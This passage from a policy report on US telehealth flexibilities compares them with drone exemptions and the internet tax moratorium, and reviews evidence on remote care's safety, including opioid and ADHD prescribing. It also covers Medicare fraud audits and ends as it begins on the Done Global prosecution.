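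The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014. It later streamlined the process to cope with demand and had issued 1,162 by 12 August 2015, according to UPI (2015). The monthly total peaked at 419 that October. By April 2016 nearly 3,000 companies had exemptions, and General Aviation News (2016) reports that about 90 percent of them had fewer than ten employees and under $1 million in annual revenue. Real estate photography and aerial inspection were among the most common uses.

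The general rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, eleven months after the deadline. Companies could now fly small drones without an individual exemption if their pilots passed an exam. Those that already had an exemption could keep using it until it expired, usually two years after the grant, as Know Before You Fly explains, so nobody had to stop flying when the rule took effect.

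The FAA immediately started granting exceptions to the new rule's limits. AINonline (2016) counted 76 waivers on the first day, 72 of them for flying at night. Some had started as requests under the old exemption system, so the FAA had learned which limits businesses most wanted lifted and had a procedure for handling requests one at a time. In 2018 Congress repealed Section 333 and replaced it with a similar power, as the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* notes.

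The exemptions produced good information about demand, because the petitions showed who wanted to fly, with what aircraft and for what purpose. The exemptions are much weaker evidence on safety, because a count of permissions does not show how many flights took place or how many went wrong. The pilots' union ALPA complained on the first day that the new rule was "missing a key component" on safety.

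### The moratorium on internet access taxes

In 1998 Congress barred states and cities from putting new taxes on internet access for three years. It also barred taxes that treated online sales worse than ordinary ones. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so. Congress wanted to protect a young industry, and the ban eventually benefited nearly everyone with a home internet connection.

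The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions of the moratorium. The first three lasted years, running to November 2003, then, after a gap that ran into 2004, to November 2007, and then to November 2014. The other five came between 2014 and the end of 2015, and one lasted 11 days. Most were in bills to fund the government, as Medicare's telehealth extensions would be a decade later. In February 2016 Congress made the moratorium permanent in a trade law, which the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser.

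In the 2004 extension, Congress told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to study what the moratorium cost states and how it affected the spread of broadband. Both reports came out in 2006, well before the next deadline. Congress also used the early renewals to revise the law as the technology changed. In 2004 it brought broadband over telephone lines (DSL) under the moratorium and excluded internet telephone calls. It made no such changes in the five quick extensions.

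The evidence for the policy was never strong. The Congressional Research Service thought that the moratorium probably widened access somewhat, but noted that it also subsidised people who would have paid for internet access anyway. Only about 6 percent of people who did not use the internet gave its cost as the reason. A think-tank analyst who wanted the moratorium to end estimated that it could cost states and cities up to $6.5 billion a year in lost revenue, assuming that they would all charge their full sales tax.

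States and cities bore that cost, so Congress did not have to find federal savings to pay for the moratorium, whereas it would have to for permanent Medicare waivers. Even so, Congress took more than seventeen years to make the moratorium permanent, and arguments over state autonomy probably caused some of the delay.

Congress phased out the exemption that let some states keep taxing internet access, giving them until 30 June 2020 to stop. Seven of those states were collecting a combined $563 million a year. A presentation from the National Conference of State Legislatures had argued for making the exemption permanent because, without it, internet providers might challenge other state taxes in court.

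### Conditions that separate the cases

The table compares these five cases with the two telehealth flexibilities. The cases can suggest causes but cannot prove them, because they differ in many ways besides those listed and a different five might suggest other causes.

| Flexibility | Who depended on it | Was a replacement ready? | Who had to act to keep it | Could it end gradually? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
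| Privacy leniency for video calls | Clinics using consumer apps | Yes, software that met the existing rules | HHS | Yes, over 90 days | Ended in August 2023 |
| State licence waivers | Patients with out-of-state doctors, a small share of visits | Only in a few states | Each state | Yes, by exempting existing patients | Mostly ended from 2021 |
| Remote dispensing of mifepristone | Over a quarter of US abortion patients by 2025 | Yes, the 2023 rule | FDA, and now the courts | Not if a court restores the old rule at once | Permanent in 2023, now under review and in litigation |
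| Drone exemptions | Nearly 3,000 companies, mostly small | Yes, from August 2016 | FAA | Yes, as each exemption ran out | A broader general rule replaced them |
| Internet access tax moratorium | Nearly all internet subscribers | No | Congress | Yes, since states would have to pass new taxes | Permanent in 2016 |
| Medicare telehealth waivers | 6.7 million telehealth users in 2024 | No | Congress | Yes, but Congress has not tried | Temporary until the end of 2027 |
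| Remote prescribing of controlled drugs | Patients behind an estimated 7 million prescriptions in 2024 | Only from 2027 | DEA and HHS | Yes, but the agencies dropped their 2023 phase-out | A permanent rule takes over in August 2027 |

Telehealth looks fairly typical of flexibilities that many people use and nobody has replaced. The clearest pattern is that flexibilities end more easily when another rule replaces them. The privacy leniency and the drone exemptions both ended without much disruption, and in both cases people could continue the same activity under a different rule. The DEA also stopped renewing its flexibility in the old way once it had a permanent rule. But a replacement does not always bring back the restriction. The drone rule let far more companies fly than the exemptions had.

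Whether Congress or an agency has to act seems to affect how a temporary rule is extended more than whether it survives. Congress controlled the internet tax moratorium and the Medicare waivers, and it renewed both through short extensions tied to spending bills. Agencies could extend their own temporary rules without waiting for a bill.

Licence waivers don't fit the pattern on replacements, because most states ended them with no replacement ready and some patients lost their doctors. The waivers likely ended anyway because few people depended on them, and because fifty states made separate decisions on different dates, so patients and telehealth companies had no single national deadline to organise around. In the two cases that Congress controlled, one expiry date applied nationwide, which made it easier for supporters to press for another extension.

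## What is known about patient safety and quality of care

The telehealth waivers did not require anyone to report how patients fared, so researchers studying the safety of remote care had to use records that insurers, hospitals and coroners kept for other reasons. Those records are fairly good for studying visits and spending, but they contain much less about patients' health and almost nothing about people who take drugs prescribed to someone else.

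Much of the research also came after the decisions it could have informed. In December 2022, Congress extended the Medicare waivers to the end of 2024, four months after the first large federal study of remote addiction treatment appeared and six months before MedPAC's report. The DEA had more evidence in May 2023, because three federal studies of opioid addiction had appeared by then. For stimulants, the American Journal of Psychiatry did not publish a comparison of remote and in-person patients until June 2025, after the DEA had extended remote prescribing three times.

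### Why a direct comparison misleads

The simplest way to judge remote care is to compare patients who used it with patients who went to a clinic, but the two groups may differ in health because patients were not assigned to one or the other.

The University of Michigan's *Does getting ADHD drugs via telehealth increase addiction risk?* describes a study with this problem. Researchers used insurance records to follow 77,153 people aged 12 to 64 who started a stimulant for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 2021 and had no diagnosis of substance use disorder (addiction) in the year before. More than 21,000 started through a remote visit. Within a year, 3.7 percent of them had been diagnosed with substance use disorder, compared with 3.2 percent of those who started in person.

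The remote starters were also much more likely to have anxiety, depression or another psychiatric condition, and these conditions raise the risk of addiction however a patient gets a prescription. Under ordinary assumptions, this difference could explain the whole gap. In a hypothetical example, 42.5 percent of remote starters and 30 percent of in-person starters have a psychiatric condition. Within a year, 6 percent of people with a condition and 2 percent of people without one develop a substance use disorder, whether they started by video or in person. These invented figures produce the same totals as the real data.

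| Per 1,000 patients | Started remotely | Started in person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a psychiatric condition | 425 | 300 |
| Of these, develop a disorder (6 percent) | 25.5 | 18 |
| Without a psychiatric condition | 575 | 700 |
| Of these, develop a disorder (2 percent) | 11.5 | 14 |
| Total who develop a disorder | 37 (3.7 percent) | 32 (3.2 percent) |

Statisticians call this selection bias. They usually correct for it by adjustment, which in effect compares remote and in-person patients who have similar characteristics, such as depression. When the Michigan team adjusted for psychiatric conditions and other differences, the gap disappeared for the group as a whole, but not for adults aged 26 to 34.

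Adjustment can only account for differences that appear in the records. Two patients with the same diagnosis of depression can differ greatly in how ill they are, and insurance records rarely show it. Adjustment can also overcorrect. If clinicians who work by video record anxiety more readily than clinicians in an office, some of the difference in psychiatric conditions between their patients comes from how clinicians record diagnoses, and adjusting for it could hide a real risk.

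### Medical care in general

MedPAC tried to get around the problem by comparing places instead of patients. For its *Mandated report* (2023), it worked with the American Institutes for Research to rank about 3,400 local hospital areas by how much telehealth their traditional Medicare patients used in the second half of 2021. Patients in the top third averaged 679 telehealth visits per 1,000 people in those six months, compared with 174 in the bottom third. Two years earlier, the rates had been similar, at 23 and 28.

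The team then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an outcome in the low-telehealth areas from the change in the high-telehealth areas. Two of the outcome measures counted hospital admissions and emergency visits that good outpatient care can often prevent, such as those for a diabetic crisis. A third counted patients' encounters with clinicians.

| Measure | Low-telehealth areas, 2019 to 2021 | High-telehealth areas, 2019 to 2021 | Difference between the changes |
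| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients | 25.40 to 17.89 | 23.54 to 17.42 | 1.39 |
| Preventable emergency visits per 1,000 patients | 46.22 to 37.73 | 36.05 to 27.74 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Clinician encounters per patient | 8.64 to 8.39 | 11.28 to 11.12 | 0.10 |

Preventable admissions fell by 7.51 in the low-telehealth areas and by 6.12 in the high-telehealth areas, so admissions in the high-telehealth areas ended up 1.39 higher than if they had fallen as much as in the others. Comparing the two declines removes any fixed difference between the areas, such as older patients or more hospital beds, and anything that changed equally everywhere.

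The method doesn't remove the effects of changes that hit one group harder. It assumes that, without the extra telehealth, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which researchers call parallel trends. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together beforehand. When MedPAC's team compared 2018 with 2019, emergency visits and total spending passed this test, but admissions and clinician encounters did not. The team attributed the failures to the small size of the differences.

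MedPAC's results were also uncertain because about 77 percent of patients in the high-telehealth areas lived in cities, compared with 24 percent in the low-telehealth areas, and because the second half of 2021 included the Delta wave of COVID-19 and the start of Omicron. MedPAC saw the same pattern when it repeated the analysis with urban areas only, but it still declined to call any of the results causal.

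The study concluded that more telehealth went with little change in measured quality, slightly better access for some patients and slightly higher costs. "Little change" is a mild description of the admissions result. The difference of 1.39 is about 6 percent of the 2019 rate, and it grew to 1.63 after the team adjusted for other factors. If telehealth caused the difference, there was one extra admission for roughly every 370 extra telehealth visits, which would matter. However, the admissions measure failed the parallel-trends test, which is a better reason to discount the result than its size.

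The emergency figures show another weakness of the method, which is that the answer can depend on how researchers measure change. Both groups had about eight fewer emergency visits per 1,000 patients, so MedPAC found no difference. But the high-telehealth areas started from a lower level, so their visits fell by 23 percent and the others' by 18 percent. In proportional terms, patients in the high-telehealth areas did better. (Admissions look worse for telehealth either way.)

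A much larger study appeared in May 2026. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* followed 3.04 million continuously insured adults, including people with Medicare, Medicaid and commercial plans. It compared the fifth of hospital regions that used telemedicine most in 2020 (40.7 percent of visits) with the fifth that used it least (2.5 percent), measuring proportional change between 2019 and the period from 2021 to October 2023.

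Visits fell by 2.4 percent more in the high-use regions, and spending by 0.5 percent more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error ran from 8.1 percent fewer visits to 3.6 percent more, and from 13.1 percent lower spending to 13.9 percent higher. Emergency visits were 11 percent lower, also within the margin of error. The researchers also compared spending on injuries, where a difference would have pointed to a flaw in the method because injuries such as broken bones have to be treated in person. They found no significant difference, although the margin of error was wide there too.

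The researchers conclude that telehealth is unlikely to raise spending much in the near term. Their study does make a large increase less likely, and it is evidence against the fear that video visits would add to office visits rather than replace them. It can't settle the budget argument in Congress, because the sums in dispute are too small for it to detect. For traditional Medicare patients, its margin of error on spending ran from 7 percent lower to 12 percent higher. CBO expects the Medicare waivers to cost about $2.1 billion in fiscal 2027, or about $30 for each of the roughly 70 million people on Medicare. That is about a third of 1 percent of the roughly $9,300 that the study's average patient cost in 2019.

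The study's count of visits also excludes those for mental health and addiction, because the trends in those visits were not parallel before the pandemic. This is a serious gap, because MedPAC found that mental, behavioural and developmental disorders made up the largest share of Medicare's telehealth spending in 2021, at 34 percent.

Other research on Medicare patients has reached broadly similar conclusions. According to the 2026 study, a 2024 Health Affairs paper by Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues compared health systems and found that adopting telemedicine had modest effects on patients' use of care and on spending. Later work found slightly lower spending in the 30 days after a remote visit, and less spending on tests and treatments of little value.

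#### Known illnesses and new ones

Averages over all medical care can hide differences between kinds of visit. In a study of more than 40 million commercially insured adults that MedPAC reviewed, patients with a new, sudden illness who were first seen remotely were more likely than those first seen in person to need a further visit, go to an emergency department or enter hospital. The opposite was true for chronic illnesses. In another study, patients who had a remote follow-up after an emergency visit returned to the emergency department more often than those who saw a doctor in person.

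Video plausibly works better when the doctor already knows the diagnosis than when finding it requires a physical exam, such as pressing on the patient's stomach. Differences in which patients use video could also produce this pattern. Clinics may offer video to stable chronic patients and ask unstable ones to come in, while people with a sudden illness may take whichever appointment is soonest.

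South Korea also allowed telemedicine temporarily during the pandemic, with similar results for chronic illness. *Temporary Telemedicine Policy and Chronic Disease Management in South Korea* used difference-in-differences on national insurance claims. Patients with high blood pressure or diabetes who used telemedicine had medicine available on a larger share of days and were not admitted to hospital more often. The study covers only the first year, and patients chose whether to use telemedicine.

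The clearest result for mental health is that patients received more care at practices that used telemedicine heavily. *Use of Telemedicine and Quality of Care Among Medicare Enrollees* grouped people with serious mental illness by how much their practice used telemedicine. Patients of the practices that used it most had 1.94 more mental health visits a year than expected from the trend at the practices that used it least, an increase of 13 percent. Most of the increase was in counselling and therapy. More visits are probably good for people who often drop out of treatment, but they do not necessarily mean better health.

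In MedPAC's 2022 survey, more than 90 percent of patients who had used telehealth were very or somewhat satisfied with it. In MedPAC's focus groups, though, many patients thought remote visits were less thorough and unsuitable for some problems. One was happy to see a therapist by video but wanted to see a urologist in person.

### Opioid addiction

Buprenorphine and methadone are themselves opioids, and patients who take them steadily are less likely to overdose. The benefit depends on staying in treatment, so researchers look first at how long patients stay.

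Jones, Shoff and colleagues (2022), in *Receipt of Telehealth Services, Receipt and Retention of Medications*, compared two groups of traditional Medicare patients who had just begun care for opioid addiction. The first group, of 105,240 patients, started between March and August 2019, and the second, of 70,538, started in the same months of 2020. The share who received any remote addiction care was 0.6 percent in the first group and 19.6 percent in the second.

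Among the 8,854 patients in the later group who received medication, those with remote care had 27 percent higher odds of having it on at least 80 percent of days. The overall gain was smaller, as the share of buprenorphine patients who reached that 80 percent level rose from 31 percent in the earlier group to 33 percent in the later one.

Patients with remote care also had about a third lower odds of an overdose that needed medical treatment, but this difference may partly reflect which patients received remote care. Patients who also had problems with stimulants or "other psychoactive" drugs were less likely to receive remote care and more likely to overdose, though patients with sedative problems were more likely to do both. The study adjusted for these diagnoses, but people who keep video appointments may also have steadier housing, a working phone and more support at home, which claims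 data don't record.

If telehealth cut the odds of an overdose by a third for one patient in five, the share of all patients with an overdose should have fallen by about one percentage point. It fell only from 18.5 to 18.4 percent. Overdose deaths across the country rose by about 30 percent between 2019 and 2020, so a general rise in overdoses could have masked a real benefit, but the figures are also consistent with no benefit.

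The following year, in *Association of Receipt of Opioid Use Disorder–Related Telehealth Services*, the same team (Jones, Shoff and colleagues, 2023) linked these patients to death records and found that the odds of dying from an overdose were again a third lower for those with remote care. The overdose death rate for the whole group rose from 3.7 per 1,000 patients before the pandemic to 5.1.

Timing could account for some of the lower odds of death. The study counted patients as telehealth patients if they received any remote addiction care during the study period, and those who died early had less time to receive it. About 12 percent had remote care at their first visit, and nearly 20 percent had received it by the end. If deaths and later telehealth starts were both spread evenly over the period, this difference in time alone would produce an odds ratio of about 0.77 even if telehealth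 had no effect. The study reported 0.67, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.92. This calculation is crude, and the study's adjustments for how often patients received care may have removed some of the distortion. Even so, the possible distortion makes the death result much less certain than the finding on retention.

*Telemedicine Buprenorphine Initiation and Retention in Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* used 2020 records for 91,914 people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Those who started buprenorphine remotely had higher odds of staying in treatment, but their odds of a nonfatal overdose did not differ. A smaller study at the Medical University of South Carolina, *Telemedicine and increased retention in medications for opioid use disorder treatment*, also links remote visits with better retention.

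#### Deaths involving buprenorphine

The DEA was concerned about diversion as well as treatment. If remote prescribing had led to widespread diversion of buprenorphine, more people might have died with it in their blood. To check this, Tanz, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Characteristics of Buprenorphine-Involved Overdose Deaths*, used death certificates and coroners' reports from 31 states and the District of Columbia to compare the nine months before the DEA allowed remote buprenorphine prescribing with the fifteen months after.

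| Median deaths per month | July 2019 to March 2020 | April 2020 to June 2021 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All deaths involving opioids | 2,520 | 3,419 | +36 percent |
| Deaths involving buprenorphine | 67 | 85 | +27 percent |
| Deaths involving buprenorphine and illicit fentanyl | 31 | 45 | +45 percent |

Buprenorphine was involved in 2.6 percent of opioid deaths over the two years, and that share did not rise. The number of deaths involving buprenorphine rose, but nearly all of the increase came from cases that also involved illicitly made fentanyl. Ninety-three percent of all deaths involving buprenorphine also involved at least one other drug.

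Buprenorphine's share of overdose deaths is a poor measure of diversion, however. Fentanyl was driving up total deaths so fast that the share could have fallen even if diverted buprenorphine was killing more people. The number of deaths involving buprenorphine rose by about 18 a month. Investigators found evidence of current treatment with addiction medication for only a fifth of those who died with buprenorphine in their system. Some of the rest may have bought it illegally, and others may have been patients whose treatment the coroner missed. The data rule out a surge anywhere near the size of the fentanyl crisis, but they end in June 2021, when remote prescribing was 15 months old, so they can't show whether high-volume remote clinics caused problems later.

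### Stimulants

Remote care quickly became a common way to get ADHD drugs. In a federal survey from late 2023, *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults*, about 30 percent of adults with ADHD had used telehealth to get a prescription since March 2020, and 9 percent had received their diagnosis entirely by telehealth. The survey included only 444 adults with ADHD, so these figures are approximate. Prescription counts can't show whether this was good or bad, because they would rise if careless clinicians prescribed to people without ADHD or if adults who had gone undiagnosed for years finally got treatment.

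Studies of later addiction address the question more directly. Besides the Michigan study, the main one followed 7,944 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, between March 2020 and August 2023. The hospital system summarises it in a news release. The researchers asked two questions and got different answers.

Researchers first compared the 9 percent of patients who had met their prescriber only remotely with everyone else. After adjustment, they found no higher risk of a substance use disorder among the remote-only patients. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports that these patients' odds of the disorder were 15 percent lower, with a margin of error from 40 percent lower to 20 percent higher.

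The researchers then compared patients who got their first stimulant prescription remotely, about half of the total, with those who got it in person. The two groups had similar odds of most substance use disorders. But the remote group had about six times the odds of stimulant use disorder, which covers misuse of cocaine and methamphetamine as well as prescription stimulants. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the margin of error for that figure as 1.34 to 28.46.

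That range is so wide because only 19 of the 7,944 patients developed the disorder. With half the patients in each group, a sixfold difference corresponds to about 16 cases among remote starters and 3 among the others. If three of those 16 had happened to start in person, the ratio would drop to about two. The researchers think the result could be due to chance, or that people at higher risk are more likely to choose telehealth. Both are plausible, but the result could also mean that remote clinicians missed some people seeking stimulants to misuse. Distinguishing these explanations would require a larger study.

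How age affects the risk is also unclear. After adjustment, the Michigan team found a higher risk only at ages 26 to 34, and in Boston, patients aged 26 and over who started remotely had a higher risk than younger ones. The Michigan researchers suggest that young adults who have left their parents' insurance get their medicines without supervision. The two studies are not fully independent, because Timothy Wilens, a psychiatrist who has licensing agreements with the drug company Ironshore, worked on both.

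A larger problem is that both studies leave out customers who paid a telehealth company out of their own pocket. The Boston patients belonged to an established hospital system, and the Michigan patients all used insurance. Some companies that offer ADHD care entirely online have faced legal action over how they prescribed, and regulators most need to know about those companies' customers. Neither study could observe diversion, such as a student selling his Adderall to a roommate, because the sale does not give the student an addiction diagnosis and the roommate is not in the study.

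### What nobody measured

MedPAC told Congress that Medicare has no comprehensive data on laboratory results or on how patients say they feel. Medicare can tell whether a patient with diabetes had a video visit and later went to the hospital, but not whether her blood sugar improved. It also could not tell how many remote visits took place by telephone before 2023, when it began requiring clinicians to mark audio-only visits on claims. Research on earlier years therefore mostly groups telephone and video visits together. In MedPAC's 2022 survey, 25 percent of Medicare patients had had a telephone visit in the past year and 19 percent a video visit.

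The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a body of federal inspectors general, reviewed telehealth in programmes across six agencies during the first year of the pandemic, when 37 million people used it. PRAC's *Insights on Telehealth Use and Program Integrity Risks* states that there was limited information about telehealth's effect on quality of care, and lists collecting more data as a possible safeguard. Medicare pays for the visits, so it could have made the waivers conditional on clinics above a certain size reporting a few results, such as blood pressure, for both remote and in-person patients.

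Less is known about the safety and quality of remote prescribing for controlled drugs. Most studies count patients who had any remote care, including many who had also met their doctor in person. Much less research covers patients the doctor has never examined in person, the group for whom the Ryan Haight Act restricts prescribing. McGinty, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-Buprenorphine Initiations for Opioid Use Disorder Without In-Person Relationships*, set out to measure how many people began buprenorphine this way, which is a measure of access rather than safety. The pharmacy reports that start in 2028 will identify remote prescriptions, but researchers will have to link them to health and death records to learn what happened to the patients.

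### What the evidence supports for each kind of care

| Kind of care | What the studies support | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up of a known chronic illness | Remote visits seem to do about as well as clinic visits | Test results and symptoms |
| A new, sudden illness | Caution, because patients first seen remotely needed further care more often | Whether they were sicker to begin with |
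| Mental health care | Patients get more visits | Whether they get better |
| Buprenorphine for opioid addiction | Patients stay in treatment longer, and there was no surge in buprenorphine deaths up to mid-2021 | Effect on overdoses, and everything since 2021 |
| Stimulants for ADHD | No large rise in addiction among insured patients overall | Young adults, customers who pay cash, and diversion |
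| Sedatives such as Xanax, and opioid painkillers | Nothing direct, since these studies did not follow such patients | Nearly everything |

Policy only partly matches this evidence. Congress permanently allowed Medicare to cover remote mental health care at home, and the research gives no reason to reverse that decision. But the Medicare waivers treat a check on a long-standing heart condition the same as a first visit for stomach pain, although the evidence for remote care is much stronger for the heart condition. A permanent law could cover both and still require an in-person follow-up, or pay less, for certain new complaints.

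The DEA's rules fit the evidence less well. Buprenorphine has the best record of any controlled drug in these studies, yet the 2025 rule for starting it by telephone requires an in-person visit after six months, a limit none of the studies tested. The general registration opening in 2027 will let any eligible clinician prescribe Xanax to a patient they have never seen in person, but none of these studies show whether that is safe. The DEA limited telehealth prescribing of Schedule II stimulants to specialists, which is a reasonable response to a possible but unproven risk, though no study here compared specialists with other prescribers.

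## What is known about fraud

The term "telehealth fraud" often covers three kinds of conduct. Some clinicians bill Medicare for remote visits that never happened, or that were shorter or simpler than they claimed. Some marketers and suppliers use a real or fake remote call to get a doctor's order for a back brace or genetic test that the patient does not need. Some companies sell easy prescriptions for controlled drugs.

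| Conduct | Where the money comes from | Did it depend on the 2020 waivers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False billing for remote visits | Medicare's payment for the visit | Largely, because Medicare paid for few remote visits before |
| Unneeded equipment and tests | Medicare's payment for the item | No, prosecutors were already bringing large cases in 2019 |
| Prescribing on demand | Patients' fees, and insurers' payments for the drugs | Largely, because the law had required an in-person examination first |

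Ending Medicare's waivers would therefore cut off most of the money for false remote visits but leave the equipment schemes in business.

### Billing for remote visits

The most widely quoted figures come from *Medicare Telehealth Services During the First Year of the Pandemic* (2022), a report by HHS-OIG, the inspector general's office that audits HHS programmes and investigates fraud in them. The office analysed the claims of about 742,000 clinicians who billed Medicare for remote care between March 2020 and February 2021, and flagged 1,714 of them (0.23 percent) as a high risk to Medicare. Those 1,714 clinicians had billed for about half a million patients, and traditional Medicare had paid them $127.7 million.

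The analysts calculated seven measures for each clinician and flagged anyone who crossed the threshold on at least one.

| Measure | Threshold | Typical clinician | Number flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charging a facility fee as well as the visit | More than 75 percent of visits | Never | 672 |
| Billing the most expensive level of visit | Every time | Rarely or never | 365 |
| Days in the year with remote billing | More than 300 | 26 | 328 |
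| Billing both traditional Medicare and a Medicare Advantage plan for one service | More than 20 percent of services | Never | 138 |
| Average time billed per visit | More than 2 hours | 21 minutes | 86 |
| Patients billed for in the year | At least 2,000 | 21 | 76 |
| Ordering medical equipment after a remote visit | At least half of patients | 3 percent | 67 |

(Eighteen clinicians crossed two thresholds, so the last column adds up to 1,732.) A clinic can charge a facility fee for hosting a patient during a video call with a doctor elsewhere. The doctor cannot charge the fee, because billing for both the call and the fee implies that doctor and patient were in the same building.

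HHS-OIG set very high thresholds, all above the cut-off given by a rule, named after John Tukey, that statisticians often use to identify extreme values. The rule triples the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles and adds the result to the 75th percentile. In an invented example, if a quarter of clinicians billed on fewer than 8 days and a quarter on more than 70, the gap would be 62 and the cut-off 256 days. One clinician HHS-OIG identified billed for more than 27,400 patients, an average of 75 a day with no days off.

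Even so, the figure does not prove fraud. The analysts worked from claims, and HHS-OIG says that finding fraud would take further investigation. Some of the 672 clinicians who charged the facility fee may have misunderstood the rule. Medicare's "incident to" rule lets staff bill under a supervisor's number, so a doctor who billed for thousands of patients may have been supervising staff who made the calls. But HHS-OIG thought it highly improbable that anyone could properly supervise care for so many people, which is a reason to investigate such billing.

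The figure is not an upper limit either. A clinician who billed on 299 days, or for 1,999 patients, was not flagged for it. More than 18,000 clinicians billed both kinds of Medicare for the same service at least once, but the analysts flagged only the 138 who did it often. They left out hospitals and other institutions, as well as telemarketing schemes in which nobody billed for a visit. Because of "incident to" billing, they also could not look for clinicians who billed more than 24 hours of work in a day.

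Medicare also did fewer checks than usual during the pandemic. CMS paused several program integrity activities, which aim to prevent fraud, waste and abuse. These included medical review, in which Medicare's reviewers compare a claim with the patient's records. CMS told HHS-OIG that it had kept analysing claims with its automated Fraud Prevention System. Such software can find unusual patterns, but it cannot tell whether an ordinary-looking visit took place.

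CMS played down the result, pointing out that the flagged clinicians had received about 2.5 percent of traditional Medicare's telehealth payments, which implies a total of roughly $5 billion. The 2.5 percent figure doesn't measure the fraud rate, because some payments to the flagged clinicians were probably legitimate and some clinicians who weren't flagged probably committed fraud.

### Audits of individual visits

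A random sample avoids the problem of thresholds because every visit has a chance of selection. HHS-OIG's *Medicare Generally Paid for Evaluation and Management Services Provided via Telehealth* covers ordinary consultations from March to November 2020, when Medicare paid $1.4 billion for more than 19 million of them by telehealth. Auditors checked a random sample of 110 against Medicare's rules, and 105 passed. The other five, for which Medicare had paid $446, failed mostly because of clerical errors or records that the auditors could not get. The audit made no recommendations.

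Telehealth's supporters have cited this result, and the Alliance for Connected Care's *Telehealth Provided to Medicare Beneficiaries Complied with Medicare Requirements* presents it as an answer to concerns about improper payments. The result is reassuring about routine error but is much weaker evidence about deliberate fraud, which is rarer and harder to detect in a file because a dishonest clinician can write a convincing record. If one visit in a hundred were fraudulent, a simple random sample of 110 would contain no fraudulent visits about a third of the time.

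But HHS-OIG's *Medicare Improperly Paid Providers for Some Psychotherapy Services* found that 128 of 216 sampled days of patients' treatment from the first pandemic year did not meet Medicare's requirements. Auditors estimated that $580 million of the $1 billion Medicare spent on psychotherapy was improper, including $348 million for telehealth. The telehealth amount, for a single type of care, is nearly three times what Medicare paid all 1,714 flagged clinicians.

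Improper billing is not necessarily fraud, however. In a typical case, the therapist had not recorded how long the session lasted. Becker's Behavioral Health's *$580M in psychotherapy improperly billed to Medicare in 2020, HHS says* reports error rates of 61 percent for telehealth and 57 percent for in-person therapy, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of about 100 each. Telehealth accounted for more of the money mainly because more of the therapy had moved online. HHS-OIG had also found high error rates at four psychotherapy providers before the pandemic, so the waivers did not create the problem.

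More recent work looks at services that Medicare does not formally class as telehealth. Medicare's payments for remote patient monitoring rose from $15 million in 2019 to $536 million in 2024, according to HHS-OIG's *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare*, and some practices' billing jumped suddenly. The American Hospital Association relays the inspector general's warning about companies that enrol patients through unsolicited contact and then usually bill for monitoring that never happens. CMS requires a practice to have seen the patient before it bills for monitoring, but a telehealth visit is enough. The waivers may therefore make this scheme easier, even though the fraudulent bills are for monitoring rather than telehealth.

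The latest audit, which covers virtual check-ins and online messages with clinicians, involves much smaller sums. HHS-OIG estimated that automatic checks on claims could have saved Medicare up to $2.3 million.

### Whether Medicare acted on the findings

HHS-OIG made five recommendations with its 2022 figures. HHS-OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* shows where they stood on 11 September 2026.

| Recommendation to CMS | CMS's position | Status |
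| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow up on the 1,714 clinicians | Agrees | Closed as implemented, November 2024 |
| Monitor telehealth more closely | Agrees | Closed as implemented, March 2025 |
| Teach clinicians how to bill correctly | Agrees | Open |
| Show when staff delivered an "incident to" visit | Partly agrees | Open |
| Identify telehealth companies that bill Medicare | Disagrees | Open, with the next update due in September 2027 |

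The tracker does not include the results of the follow-up. CMS could report how many of the 1,714 committed fraud, how many made mistakes and how many had a good explanation. Those numbers would do more to settle the argument than another count of suspicious claims.

Medicare's data had no field identifying telehealth companies, so HHS-OIG had to read the names under which the flagged clinicians billed to link 41 of them to such companies. It suggested adding a question to Medicare's provider enrollment form. In 2022 CMS replied that the risk from these companies was "unclear" and that it had its own ways of identifying them. The risk is unclear partly because outside researchers cannot separate the companies' claims from other claims.

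CMS had a better reason to hesitate over "incident to" billing. It argued that a billing code would do little unless the claim form also named the person who treated the patient, and CMS does not control the form. Congress required billing codes anyway in February 2026. They should fill part of both gaps, but they came almost six years after the waivers began.

### Equipment and tests ordered after a remote call

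In a typical equipment scheme, a telemarketer phones older people, offers them something free and collects their Medicare numbers. A doctor signs an order after a brief call or none. A supplier or laboratory then bills Medicare for the item and shares the payment with whoever found the patient. These schemes don't depend on Medicare paying for the call, so the limits on telehealth payment did little to prevent them.

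In September 2019, six months before the first waiver, federal prosecutors charged 35 people over genetic testing schemes that had cost more than $2.1 billion, according to OPM OIG's *Federal Law Enforcement Action Involving Fraudulent Genetic Testing Results in Charges*.

Before 2020, Medicare required an in-person visit before a doctor ordered certain equipment. CMS waived this safeguard in most cases during the pandemic. The 67 clinicians flagged on that measure billed for remote visits and ordered more than $28 million of equipment in total. One doctor ordered more than $9 million of it for over 400 patients the doctor had no established relationship with. The waiver probably made such schemes easier, but the same conduct was already profitable without it.

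The method has changed little, as a June 2026 case shows. In the Justice Department's *Northern District of Texas Charges 13 Health Care Fraudsters* (2026), prosecutors allege that telemarketers for an equipment company posed as Medicare representatives. The company submitted about 3,700 claims totaling $2.3 million, and Medicare paid $1.2 million.

### Done Global

Done Global, a California company, sold online ADHD treatment by monthly subscription. In November 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted its founder and chief executive, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. The fullest accounts are two government press releases, the DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted* and the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026). Both give the prosecution's side, but the jury convicted on every charge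 the releases list.

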